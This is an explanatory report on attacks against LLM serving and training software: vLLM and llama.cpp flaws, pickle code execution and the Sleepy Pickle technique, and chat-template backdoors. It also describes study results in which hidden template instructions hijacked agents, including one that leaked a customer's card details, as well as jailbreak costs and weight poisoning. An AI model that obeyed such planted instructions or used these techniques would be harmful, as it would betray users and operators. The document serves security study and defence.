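# Attacks on the software that runs and trains language models

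## What software runs a language model, and where can outside data enter it?

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training and stored in one or more files. To get an answer from the model, someone has to run an inference engine, a program that loads the weights, takes in requests and generates text. The inference engine and the software that trained the model are ordinary programs written in Python, C++ and GPU code, and they have flaws like other software. An implementation attack exploits a flaw in the code that loads, runs or trains a model. In a jailbreak, the code works as designed, and the attacker uses prompts to get a harmful answer from the model.

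Two engines, vLLM and llama.cpp, serve as examples here. vLLM is an open-source engine from the University of California, Berkeley. According to PyTorch's *vLLM*, it is built for large-scale production traffic on data-center hardware. llama.cpp also runs on PCs, phones and small devices. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined the five engines with the most stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, including both of these. llama.cpp had about 76,000 stars.

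### One request, from the web to the GPU and back

In the standard layout in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a server with four GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) handles a user's chat message with six processes: one API server, one engine core and one worker per GPU. Each process is a running program with its own memory.

The API server receives the message over the web as a list of turns, each with a role such as "user" or "system". A language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens (word fragments, each with a number), so the chat template, a small program that comes with the model, joins the turns into one text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models, gives the example of two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base that need different markers around the user's turn. The wrong markers would make either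 model drastically worse. After the template has run, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The API server also loads any images or audio in the message.

The API server then passes the request to the engine core through ZMQ, a messaging library. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps, based on the code as of August 2025. The request joins a queue. At every step, a scheduler picks which requests to run and reserves space for them in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the engine doesn't have to recompute text it has already processed. The space is divided into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. If a prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one, the engine reuses the earlier blocks, by default even when they came from another user's request.

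The GPU workers join all the running requests into one long sequence, run the model over it and choose the next token for each request. A mask prevents the model from using one request's tokens when it processes another. The process repeats for each request until the model generates a stop token or the request reaches its length limit.

The serving code determines which requests share a cache and a batch, so isolation between users depends on how the engine keeps track of each request's data. For this reason, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the serving layer as a security boundary separate from the model.

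More code may act on the output. If the client asked for a strict format, a grammar library rules out tokens that would break it, and Gordic points out that vLLM relies on third-party code for this. If the model can call tools, such as search, a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the generated text. The API server turns the tokens back into text and sends the answer.

llama.cpp's server does nearly all of this inside one C++ process. As llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* lays out, each web request gets its own thread, a strand of execution that shares memory with the others. These threads parse the request, apply the template, tokenize, and later format the answer and keep track of tool calls. A single further thread runs the model for everyone, with a "slot" for each request in progress. The threads hand work to each other through queues in memory, so there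 is no internal network traffic unless the operator adds the optional component that spreads the model over several machines. The price is that no process boundary separates the code that parses a stranger's request from the memory that holds the model and everybody's conversations.

### One checkpoint, from the training cluster to the server

A checkpoint is a file holding a model's weights, sometimes with other saved training state. Training software runs on a cluster of machines that constantly exchange data, and it writes checkpoints as it runs. To release the finished model, a developer uploads the weights to a public hub along with a configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template and sometimes Python code.

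After a lab releases a model, other people rework its files. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, a model usually starts out in PyTorch or another training framework, and someone then converts it to GGUF, llama.cpp's own format. Many copies are also quantized, which means their weights are rounded to fewer bits so that they fit on a smaller machine. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, an account of flaws in llama.cpp by the security company Cyera, reports that such copies appear within days of a major release. The file on a home user's laptop may therefore come from someone other than the lab whose name is on the model.

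When an operator starts vLLM with the name of a model, the engine first reads the model's configuration, according to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*. One field names the model's type. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's software library recognises the type, another field can point to a Python module in the model's own repository, which the library imports and thereby runs. Because this lets whoever wrote the repository run code on the operator's machine, it happens only if the operator has turned on an option named `trust_remote_code`. vLLM also fetches the tokenizer and the weights. It looks for the weights in safetensors, a format that cannot carry code, and falls back on PyTorch's older format. The older format is based on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, and its files can call functions as they load.

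The `trust_remote_code` switch has not always worked. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes two model implementations in vLLM that fixed the option to "on" for some of their components. A malicious repository could therefore run code on an operator's server even if the operator had explicitly turned the option off.

New weights can also enter a server after it starts. vLLM has an interface that lets a reinforcement-learning run send new weights to a running server, and another for loading adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without altering its base weights.

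### Who controls what comes in

Outside data enters at seven main points along these two routes.

| Entry point | Who controls it | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The publisher, anyone who converted or republished the file, anyone who can alter the repository | The weight loader |
| Configuration and repository code | The same people | The start-up code, before it loads any weights |
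| Chat template | The same people | The template engine, on every chat request |
| Request | Any client who can reach the server, plus the authors of any text or media the client passes on | The web server, tokenizer and media decoders |
| Internal network message | In the intended design, only the deployment's own machines; otherwise anyone who can reach the port | The engine core, the workers and PyTorch |
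| Model output | Anyone who can influence the prompt or who shaped the weights | The tool-call parser and the user's application |
| Software dependency | Outside maintainers and whoever can publish under a package's name | Python or the operating system, at installation or start-up |

A model's publisher controls everything in the first three rows, and a user normally downloads it all together. The template is the easiest to overlook because it looks like formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested malicious templates that act only when a trigger appears in the conversation. When the template and trigger were both present, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 96% to 4% under vLLM and from 96% to 7% under llama.cpp, even though the weights were unchanged. Accuracy barely moved when only one of the two was present.

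The request row also covers data from people who aren't the server's customers. A client may send a link in place of an image, and vLLM will then download whatever is at that address, so a third party supplies the bytes that the decoder reads. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, warns that such a link can also point to services on the operator's private network.

Google's browser developers treat a model's output as outside data, even though the operator's own machine produces it. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* contains their rule that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input should be assumed to control all of its output. An attacker can meet that condition by controlling a web page that a user asks the model to summarise.

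Dependencies, the broadest category, include the web server, media decoders, tokenizers and numerical libraries that llama.cpp and vLLM rely on. llama.cpp ships third-party code in a directory named "vendor", and its maintainers ask people to report flaws in that code to the original project. vLLM automatically loads most kinds of installed plugins unless the operator restricts the list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds the risk of "dependency confusion", in which an attacker tricks an installer into fetching a public package instead of a private one with the same name.

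The machine's own disk is another, smaller opening. vLLM loads compiled code and other files from cache directories without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can execute code. Anyone who can write to those directories can therefore attack the engine, which matters when several users or containers share a disk.

### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not mean to allow. The least serious kind here lets an attacker crash or stall the server, which is called denial of service. The most serious kind allows code execution, meaning the attacker can run their own instructions on the victim's machine with the permissions of the attacked program.

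Published vulnerabilities usually get a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier that lets people know they are discussing the same vulnerability. The `trust_remote_code` flaw, for instance, is CVE-2026-27893. Most published vulnerabilities also get a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which measures severity and "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

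CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in the parser that vLLM used for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the parser did not recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that executes text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any logged-in user who could get the model to put code into a tool argument could run that code on the server. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, but it affected only vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and only where the operator had turned on automatic tool calling and selected this parser. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it "Important" rather than critical because the attacker needs valid credentials. Neither rating measures how many servers ran the parser or whether anyone attacked them.

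Severity scores also depend on the scoring method. Two flaws that Cyera found in llama.cpp's server score 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. Counting CVEs is a poor way to find out which engine is safer, partly because projects differ in what they accept as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* excludes denial-of-service bugs in the server, as well as flaws in its web interface or in experimental features.

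### How Python and C++ fail

Python manages memory automatically, so a program written purely in Python will not normally write past the end of a list into other memory. However, several Python operations can turn data into running code, including calling `eval()`, loading a pickle file, and importing a module named in a configuration file. When outside data reaches one of these operations, the attacker's instructions run every time, with no further defenses to defeat. Both vLLM flaws described so far are of this kind.

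In C++, programmers have to manage memory themselves. Code that relies on a length read from a file may write beyond the space it set aside. Code may also keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, an error known as use-after-free. Cyera found two such errors in llama.cpp's server. Errors like these are called memory corruption, and they usually cause a crash. Using them to execute code is harder, because the attacker has to control what lies in the damaged memory and get around modern operating systems' defences.

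The split is only a tendency, since engines mix the languages. vLLM's upper layers are largely Python, but the PyTorch and GPU code beneath them is written in C++ and related languages. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes how a user could cause an out-of-bounds write by sending vLLM a serialized array of numbers, because PyTorch had stopped checking one kind of array by default. Conversely, Debian's package of llama.cpp contains about 30,000 lines of Python alongside 354,000 of C++ and 51,000 of C.

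Chromium's developers treat every model as memory-unsafe code. They require any model that handles complex untrusted data, such as images, audio or video, to run in a sandbox, which is a confined process with few rights. They don't count plain text as complex if the software only tokenizes it.

### What an attacker inside the process can reach

An attacker who gains code execution in an engine can access everything the engine can, including the model's weights. If the model is private, the weights may be its owner's most valuable property. In the example in vLLM's architecture guide, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes across 16 GPUs, so an attacker confined to one worker would have access to only about 50 gigabytes. Copying the whole model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly two hours, long enough for a watchful operator to notice. If anyone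 can download the model, an attacker gains little by stealing the weights, but can still alter them or the model's answers without users knowing.

Conversations are easier to steal. Web encryption protects a message only until it reaches the server, because the engine needs readable text. An intruder in the API server can therefore read prompts and answers as they pass through, including any documents users have pasted in.

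When vLLM runs on several machines through Ray, a framework for distributing programs, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker. Operators often keep secrets in those variables, and vLLM's developers suggest excluding some from the copy, including Hugging Face access tokens and cloud storage keys. Keys that an operator gave only to the front-end machine may otherwise end up on the GPU machines too.

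An attacker who gets into one machine in a Ray cluster can also reach the others, because under Ray's security model, anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on any machine in it. vLLM's developers follow that model and treat the whole cluster as a single zone of trust. Messages between vLLM's machines are also unprotected by default, which gives an intruder on that network another way to move between machines.

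What an attacker can reach depends on how the engine is installed. An engine in a locked-down container, with no stored keys and no route to other machines, exposes its model and its current users. If llama.cpp is started from the owner's account on a laptop without a sandbox, it runs with the owner's rights, so an attacker who takes it over can open the owner's files.

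## How does attacking the code differ from attacking what the model has learned?

An attacker can do harm with a language model without getting into the engine's process, by exploiting behaviour the model has learned. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets a harmful result from a model whose code works as designed. A backdoor trained into the weights, which makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears, is the same kind of attack. So is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a web page or document that it reads during a task.

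Early research on machine-learning security mostly studied inputs that fool a correctly working algorithm. Two papers from 2017 studied attacks on the code instead. They deal mainly with image recognition and predate today's language models, but the distinction they drew between the two kinds of attack applies to those models too.

### Two studies from 2017

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for bugs that make a machine-learning program give a wrong answer with no visible sign of an error. They assumed an attacker who can read the program's source code and control some of its inputs, but can't stop other people from supplying theirs.

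Stevens and colleagues adapted fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly runs a program on randomly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. An ordinary fuzzer misses wrong answers because they don't crash the program. To find them, the team used what they call steered fuzzing. For OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, they started from a photograph in which the software found a face. They prevented the fuzzer from detecting ordinary crashes in the image-reading code, then made the program crash on purpose whenever it found no face. The fuzzer therefore recorded altered images in which OpenCV no longer found the face.

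After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a photograph that clearly shows a person when opened in Google Photos, but in which OpenCV detects nobody. The method worked in all five trials. The photograph resembles an adversarial example, the kind of input this field usually studies, but the cause was an error in OpenCV's rendering code. The code decoded a valid JPEG file incorrectly, so the face detector received a damaged picture and may itself have been working correctly.

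An ordinary adversarial example exploits the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for it, in which *f* is the classifier and *x* is an input that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x* + *r* is still a valid input. To find *r*, the attacker needs information about *f*. Some methods require knowledge of the model's internals because they use its gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the output. Others need only the model's confidence scores, or only its final labels.

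Stevens and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't depend on the learned model and succeeds on the first attempt. That is true of the finished picture, which should defeat any detector that uses the same decoder. The search for that picture was less independent of the model, because it relied on the detector's output millions of times. But an attacker can run the whole search on a private copy of the software, without querying the victim's system.

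In all, the team found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a program that sorts malware samples into families), one in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files. They could exploit six of the seven. They disclosed five, and the three that allowed code execution or a crash received CVE IDs. The bugs that only produced wrong results received no CVE, and many of them were labelled "WONTFIX".

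*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three deep-learning frameworks popular at the time. It reported flaws that received 15 CVE IDs, all in packages that the frameworks depend on and 11 of them in OpenCV. Caffe alone relied on more than 130 other libraries. The researchers used one crafted image to open a remote command line on a machine running a sample Caffe program. They also argued that memory corruption could cause misclassification, either by overwriting the result or by making the program skip part of the model, but they presented this as a possibility.

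Xiao and colleagues wrote that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed the bugs that Stevens and colleagues had found earlier. Stevens and colleagues, however, reported that the maintainers had acknowledged three of them by January 2016.

### Are implementation attacks "strictly more powerful"?

Stevens and colleagues claim that exploiting bugs in the code allows "strictly more powerful attacks" than the classic methods. Someone who poisons a data set or disguises a malware sample may shift the overall result, but normally can't change what other people submitted. The best evidence for the claim is a memory-corruption bug in Malheur, through which one malformed archive could overwrite the table of numbers that describes every sample, including other people's.

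They tested this with address randomization turned off. With this standard defence, the operating system shuffles where data sits in memory, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Even so, attacking the code does reach further than attacking what the model has learned. In a language-model server, code execution in the engine exposes every user's conversation, whereas a jailbreak normally changes only the attacker's own.

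"Strictly" goes too far, though, because most bugs give an attacker much less than code execution. Xiao and colleagues list 15 flaws and give a crash or denial of service as the threat for 12 of them. Crashing a server won't get a forbidden answer out of the model. The claim does hold for the most serious flaws, because an attacker who can run code in the engine can switch off its filters, alter the weights or copy them, and so can achieve anything a jailbreak could. But that attacker first needs such a flaw in the version the target is running.

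How hard it is to attack the code depends on whether the attacker has a particular target in mind. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 688 code repositories and 251 published vulnerabilities, reports that AI projects tend to build the same functions separately and repeat each other's mistakes. Its tool for finding variants of known flaws found more than 20 new vulnerabilities in 20 projects. Developers have acknowledged 11 of these vulnerabilities so far. An attacker willing to target any AI project will therefore probably find a way into one, but may find nothing when trying to break into a particular well-maintained server.

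A jailbreak doesn't need a bug in the code. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

Cost estimates show a similar pattern. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently across many kinds of harmful request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost differed by more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the cheapest to jailbreak, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The accompanying paper, *AI Security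 Leaderboard* (2026), explains that this figure is a statistical lower bound based on 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. The paper also reports 500 combinations guided by experts. An attacker with a new idea might still succeed for less, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

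### Reliability and reach

Attacks on some software flaws, such as passing outside text to `eval()`, work every time. Attacks that rely on memory corruption are less dependable, but the attacker can often test the attack first on an identical copy of the software.

A prompt that exploits a model's learned behaviour may work on one attempt and fail on the next, or work on one model and fail on a similar one. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that anyone who reports a flaw in a model's outputs state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

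In the study of malicious chat templates described earlier, the average accuracy of all 18 models fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. Results were more uneven on a set of agent tasks, where *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that the hidden instructions took control of GPT-OSS-20B in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in only 19%. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often stayed on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it was complete. The researchers regard the lower rate as an accident of how the model works rather than a safety feature.

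An implementation attack can reach whatever the attacked process can, while an attack through learned behaviour is limited by what the model can say and which tools it can use. That limit is narrow for a plain chatbot but may not be for an agent. In one demonstration from the template study, a browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop and, in the process, sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server. This happened in all four trials in which the trigger appeared, and the purchase went through normally each time. The attack worked through the agent's existing permission to run JavaScript in the browser, and the attacker never gained code execution on the server that ran the model.

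### Detection and repair

Defenders have decades of practice in spotting intrusions by looking for crashed programs, unexpected processes and connections to unfamiliar addresses. An attack through learned behaviour may produce none of these, because every request and every answer is well-formed. The wrong answers in the template study were also fluent. One affected model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for his son. The correct answer was the priesthood, but a reader who didn't already know that would have no reason to doubt the model's answer.

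Bugs that corrupt results without causing a crash are equally hard to notice. Stevens and colleagues tried a simple filter that rejects any image a second library can't open. It stopped all but 7 of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, but it didn't stop the photograph with the missing face, which was a correctly formatted file. Such bugs are also hard to find in advance. Many fuzzers choose inputs based on which parts of the code earlier inputs reached, and Xiao and colleagues point out that nearly all images take the same path through a neural network, so the fuzzer gets little guidance. When a system misclassifies something, it is also difficult to tell deliberate manipulation from insufficient training.

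The biggest practical difference is how easily the flaw can be repaired. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that most software vulnerabilities are clearly defined bugs that developers can trace to a particular part of a program and fix. A weakness in a model may come from bad training data, from weights that the developer reused, or from code that ran during training, and it may be impossible to prove which. The general types of attack also apply to almost any model. Attackers often have dozens and sometimes hundreds of ways to construct a malicious input, so blocking one leaves the others available.

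Developers respond to attacks on what a model has learned by retraining the model or putting a filter in front of it, which usually lowers the attack's success rate. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that Anthropic added an updated classifier after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific exploit in over 99% of cases. That is a good result for a filter, but a code patch can stop an attack completely, because once a developer has removed an `eval()` call, the attack that relied on it no longer works on an updated server.

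Filters and warnings can also make a model less useful. One defence in the template study adds instructions telling the agent to disregard injected commands. It cut the attack success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Patching also requires somebody to accept that the flaw is theirs. Stevens and colleagues asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive. Responsibility for a model's behaviour is even less settled. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) collected 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from AI vendors' disclosure policies. The policies mention prompt injection 14 times and jailbreaks 11 times, but seven vendors exclude some reports because they consider the reported "attack" to be expected model behaviour. In 2016, maintainers had also dismissed wrong outputs,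 even when a bug caused them.

### A two-part test

An informal rule of thumb for sorting most attacks is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model's weights were replaced with random numbers, and whether it would still work if the code were flawless.

Code is "flawless" here if it never lets anyone do something the operator didn't mean to allow. Code can work as documented and still fail this test. Pickle is supposed to call functions, so a pickle loader that runs an attacker's code is working as documented, but a person who opens a model file to get the weights doesn't mean to let its publisher run programs.

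| Attack | Works with random weights? | Works against flawless code? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle file | Yes | No | Implementation attack |
| Jailbreak | No | Yes | Learned behaviour |
| Backdoor trained into the weights | No | Yes | Learned behaviour |
| Prompt injection that makes an agent misuse a permitted tool | No | Yes | Learned behaviour |
| Chat template edited to add hidden instructions | No | Yes, if the operator accepts the template that came with the model | Learned behaviour, delivered through a program |
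| Code execution used to alter weights | The break-in does; the harmful answers don't | No | Both |

The first three rows are straightforward. The code in a malicious pickle file runs before the model produces any tokens, so the attack works regardless of the quality of the weights. If the weights were replaced with random numbers, a jailbreaker would get only gibberish, and a trained-in backdoor would be erased. Planting such a backdoor requires influence over the training data or the weights, but UK AISI, where Davies works, said in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than previously believed.

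Prompt injection works because models can't reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from ones that merely appear in a document. The agent's software works as intended when it passes the text to the model and carries out the resulting tool call. Restricting which tools the agent can use is often a good defence because it can limit the damage, but it doesn't remove the weakness in the model.

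### Where the answer is mixed

Chat templates can carry either kind of attack. CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in a Python package built around llama.cpp, let a template run code on the machine, and a sandbox fixes that. Instructions hidden in a template use only features that every template engine has to support, so even a fully patched engine inserts them into the prompt like any other text. *BadTemplate* (2026) separately demonstrated the same weakness by placing an instruction after the system prompt, without any training. The attack works because the model has learned to obey instructions in that position. In the template study, models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to subvert, though the study doesn't establish that one causes the other.

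Repairing an edited template is more like repairing software, because the template is readable text. An operator can compare it line by line with the original developer's version and delete what doesn't belong, which nobody can do with a backdoor spread across billions of weights. The comparison is harder for organisations that customise their templates, since it also shows their own changes.

Sleepy Pickle is the technique that most thoroughly mixes the two kinds of attack. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes it as "hybrid". An ordinary malicious pickle file attacks the computer that opens it. In Sleepy Pickle, the code that runs during loading tampers with the model instead, and the eventual victims are the people who use the model.

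In one demonstration, Trail of Bits used a method for editing single facts to compute a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. The change made the model output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, but left its other knowledge intact. The researchers left the stored weights untouched and added code to the file to apply the change in memory at loading time, which increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. Comparing only the stored weights with the originals would show no difference, though a checksum of the whole file would reveal the tampering.

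The bleach demonstration fails both parts of the test because it needs a flaw in the software and a working model. If the loader couldn't run code, the change would never reach the weights, and if the weights were random, the model would have no knowledge to corrupt. An attacker could get the same false answer without the flaw by publishing the edited weights openly, but that would be an attack through learned behaviour alone. The flaw helps the attacker hide the change and gives them more ways to deliver it. According to Trail of Bits, the malicious pickle file doesn't have to be a model, because it can corrupt one that the same program loads alongside it. The company's follow-up describes a variant that copies itself into later versions of the model.

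Two of the company's other demonstrations also look to the user like a misbehaving model, but they are implementation attacks. The loaded code leaves the weights alone and replaces the function that runs the model. One version secretly records what users type and reveals it when a document contains a secret word. The other adds malicious links to the model's summaries. Both would work even if the weights were random numbers, and retraining the model would not stop them.

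Attacks can also combine in the other direction. The vLLM tool-call flaw described earlier requires both a model that can write the attacker's text into a tool argument and a parser that executes it, so it also fails both parts of the test. More generally, *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that a conventional flaw can open the way to an attack on the model, and a weakness in the model can make a conventional breach worse. *SoK* (2024), a survey of systems that combine several models and programs, adds that a flaw in one layer can make the assumptions behind a known attack on another layer easier to meet. For instance, many strong adversarial-example methods assume that the attacker can see inside the model, which is possible for someone who has used a software flaw to copy the weights.

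Asking whether an attack would still work on a model with random weights is a poor test for the OpenCV photograph, because a face detector with random weights can't detect faces to begin with. A better test is whether the attack would still work on a different, well-trained detector. The damaged photograph should, because the fault occurs before the image reaches any detector, while an adversarial example may or may not.

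Some attacks pass both parts of the test and belong to neither kind. If an operator mistakenly trusts the publisher of a malicious repository and deliberately turns on `trust_remote_code` for it, the software does what the operator told it to do and the weights play no role. Similarly, when a thief logs in with a stolen password and copies the model's files, the software works as intended and the attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

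Model theft shows why the distinction matters even when the loss is the same. Bieringer and colleagues note that an attacker can copy a model's file byte by byte, or query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers. Practitioners tend to treat both as a leaked model. But limits on the number of queries won't protect a file on a badly secured server, and paying customers can still collect answers from a model whose file is perfectly secured.

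## Why can opening a model file run someone else's code?

A running program holds a model as many linked objects in memory: arrays of weights, the layers that use them, settings and names. The program saves the model by turning those objects into bytes. A program that loads the model rebuilds the objects from the bytes, which is called deserialization. Some formats only describe the data. A file in JSON, a common text format, lists numbers, text and simple containers, and the program that reads it decides what to build from them. A pickle file instead contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loader carries out.

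Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved checkpoints as ZIP archives, with the arrays of weights in separate files of plain numbers. Another file in the archive, `data.pkl`, holds the pickled object that the numbers belong to. The weights make up almost all of a large language model's archive, but the loader still has to run the instructions in `data.pkl` to put them in place.

### The pickle machine

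Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine", which is a small interpreter inside Python. The machine carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. The stack is a pile, and most instructions either put an object on top or take objects off. The memo is a numbered store for objects the machine will need again, for example because the same list appears twice in a model.

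Most instructions only handle simple data. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) gives the example of a short list. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, adds the items on top, moves them into the list and stops.

Pickle has dedicated instructions for numbers, text, lists and other basic types, but programmers also define their own types, and no format could have an instruction for each. Pickle therefore lets programmers specify a function that rebuilds objects of a given type. When a program saves such an object, pickle writes the function's name and arguments to the file. When a program loads the file, pickle calls that function with those arguments. Python handles complex numbers this way, according to *PEP 307*, the design document for a revision of the format (van Rossum and Peters, 2003). Python's `complex` function builds a complex number from two ordinary numbers, its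 real and imaginary parts.

The table shows, step by step, how the machine handles the complex number 3 + 4i. It leaves out a few bookkeeping instructions and uses an older, more readable form of the import instruction.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins complex` | Imports `complex` from the module `builtins` | `complex` |
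| BINFLOAT 3.0 | Adds a number | `complex`, 3.0 |
| BINFLOAT 4.0 | Adds a number | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | Packs the top two items into one list of arguments | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls `complex(3.0, 4.0)` and adds the result | 3 + 4i |
| STOP | Takes off the top item and returns it to the program | empty |

### The same steps with a different function

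These steps also work with functions other than `complex`, because GLOBAL imports whatever is named in the file and REDUCE calls it. Whoever writes the file chooses the name and the arguments, and can write the instructions by hand instead of saving a real object. Python's official *pickle* documentation includes a handwritten example that imports a function for passing commands to the operating system. The command in the example only prints "hello world", but a command that copies the user's passwords would run the same way.

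Pickle saves a function's name and not its code, so the function must already exist on the victim's machine. That hardly limits an attacker, because every copy of Python comes with functions that run system commands and others, such as `eval()`, that run text as Python code. The attacker can store a whole Python program in the file as text and have the pickle machine pass it to `eval()` or a similar function. The pickle machine's lack of loops, conditions and arithmetic doesn't protect the victim either, because the Python code it calls can use all three.

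Instructions other than REDUCE can also do harm. Trail of Bits points out that importing a module runs code in that module, so GLOBAL can be dangerous without a later call. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import something, call something or alter an existing object. The last kind can change objects outside the model that other parts of the program rely on.

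The victim may not notice the attack. Trail of Bits used Fickling, its tool for examining and editing pickle files, to add a command to a saved list. When Python loaded the file, it printed a message and then returned the original list intact. A model altered this way can also load and work normally. In another demonstration, Trail of Bits modified a PyTorch model so that loading it sent the files in the current folder to a remote server.

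The company was also concerned about cloud services that run their customers' models, such as Microsoft's Azure ML. Code in a malicious file would run on the provider's machines and might reach other customers' models if the provider hadn't isolated each customer's jobs.

The pickle machine keeps its instructions separate from the memory it writes to. Trail of Bits credits this design with preventing memory corruption, but an attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory to run code. Loading the file once on a test machine may not reveal the attack, because the added code can check the time, the machine's name or its language settings before it acts.

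Even looking inside a pickle file can be risky, because a Python command that displays a pickle's contents does so by loading the file. For files from untrusted sources, Python's documentation recommends `pickletools`, which lists the file's instructions without running them.

### Why Python's developers don't treat this as a bug

Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, called loading pickles from an untrusted source "insane" in a January 2003 discussion on the developers' mailing list (van Rossum, 2003, *new features for 2.3?*). He said he "didn't write pickling with safety in mind". He distinguished accidental holes, where the code fails to check for bad data, from conceptual ones, which nobody could close without redesigning pickle. The ability to call any function is a conceptual hole, because pickle needs function calls to rebuild complex numbers and many other objects, and it has no way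 to distinguish the calls the user would have wanted from the rest.

Up to version 2.2, Python tried to tell them apart by refusing to call a function during loading unless a programmer had marked it as safe. Van Rossum and Peters announced the removal of these checks in version 2.3 because they gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had done the long code review needed to show that the checks worked, and bugs in version 2.2 made them easy to get around. The developers thought people were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting protection that nobody had thoroughly examined.

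They replaced the checks with a warning not to load pickles from untrusted sources. Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the manual for version 2.2, had already advised against loading data of dubious origin, and a similar warning appears near the top of today's documentation.

Python's developers can't easily remove the dangerous instructions because they have promised that the meaning of a pickle instruction will never change and that new versions of Python will still read old files. Programmers can limit which functions a pickle may import, as restricted loaders do, but by default Python's own loader imports any function named in the file. Users therefore can't expect a Python update to solve the problem, and each program that accepts other people's pickles needs its own protection.

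### Why machine learning adopted it anyway

Pickle suited the way researchers worked. Made of Bugs' *What's with ML software and pickles?*, a 2023 post by a software engineer who had moved into machine learning, explains the appeal through an imagined researcher testing a new model design. The researcher has to send the model to a cluster, save snapshots in case a machine fails during training, and reload the finished model for experiments. With JSON, the researcher would have to write a description of the model and then code to rebuild the model from it. Pickle saves the whole object with one command, including any unusual parts the researcher has just added.

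The engineer once attributed the field's use of pickle to ignorance or laziness, but later came to see it as a reasonable tradeoff. Pickle files often break when the code around them changes, but researchers throw most experiments away within weeks. The security risk is low while the same few people write and load all the files. Pickle also comes with Python and can save nearly any kind of object.

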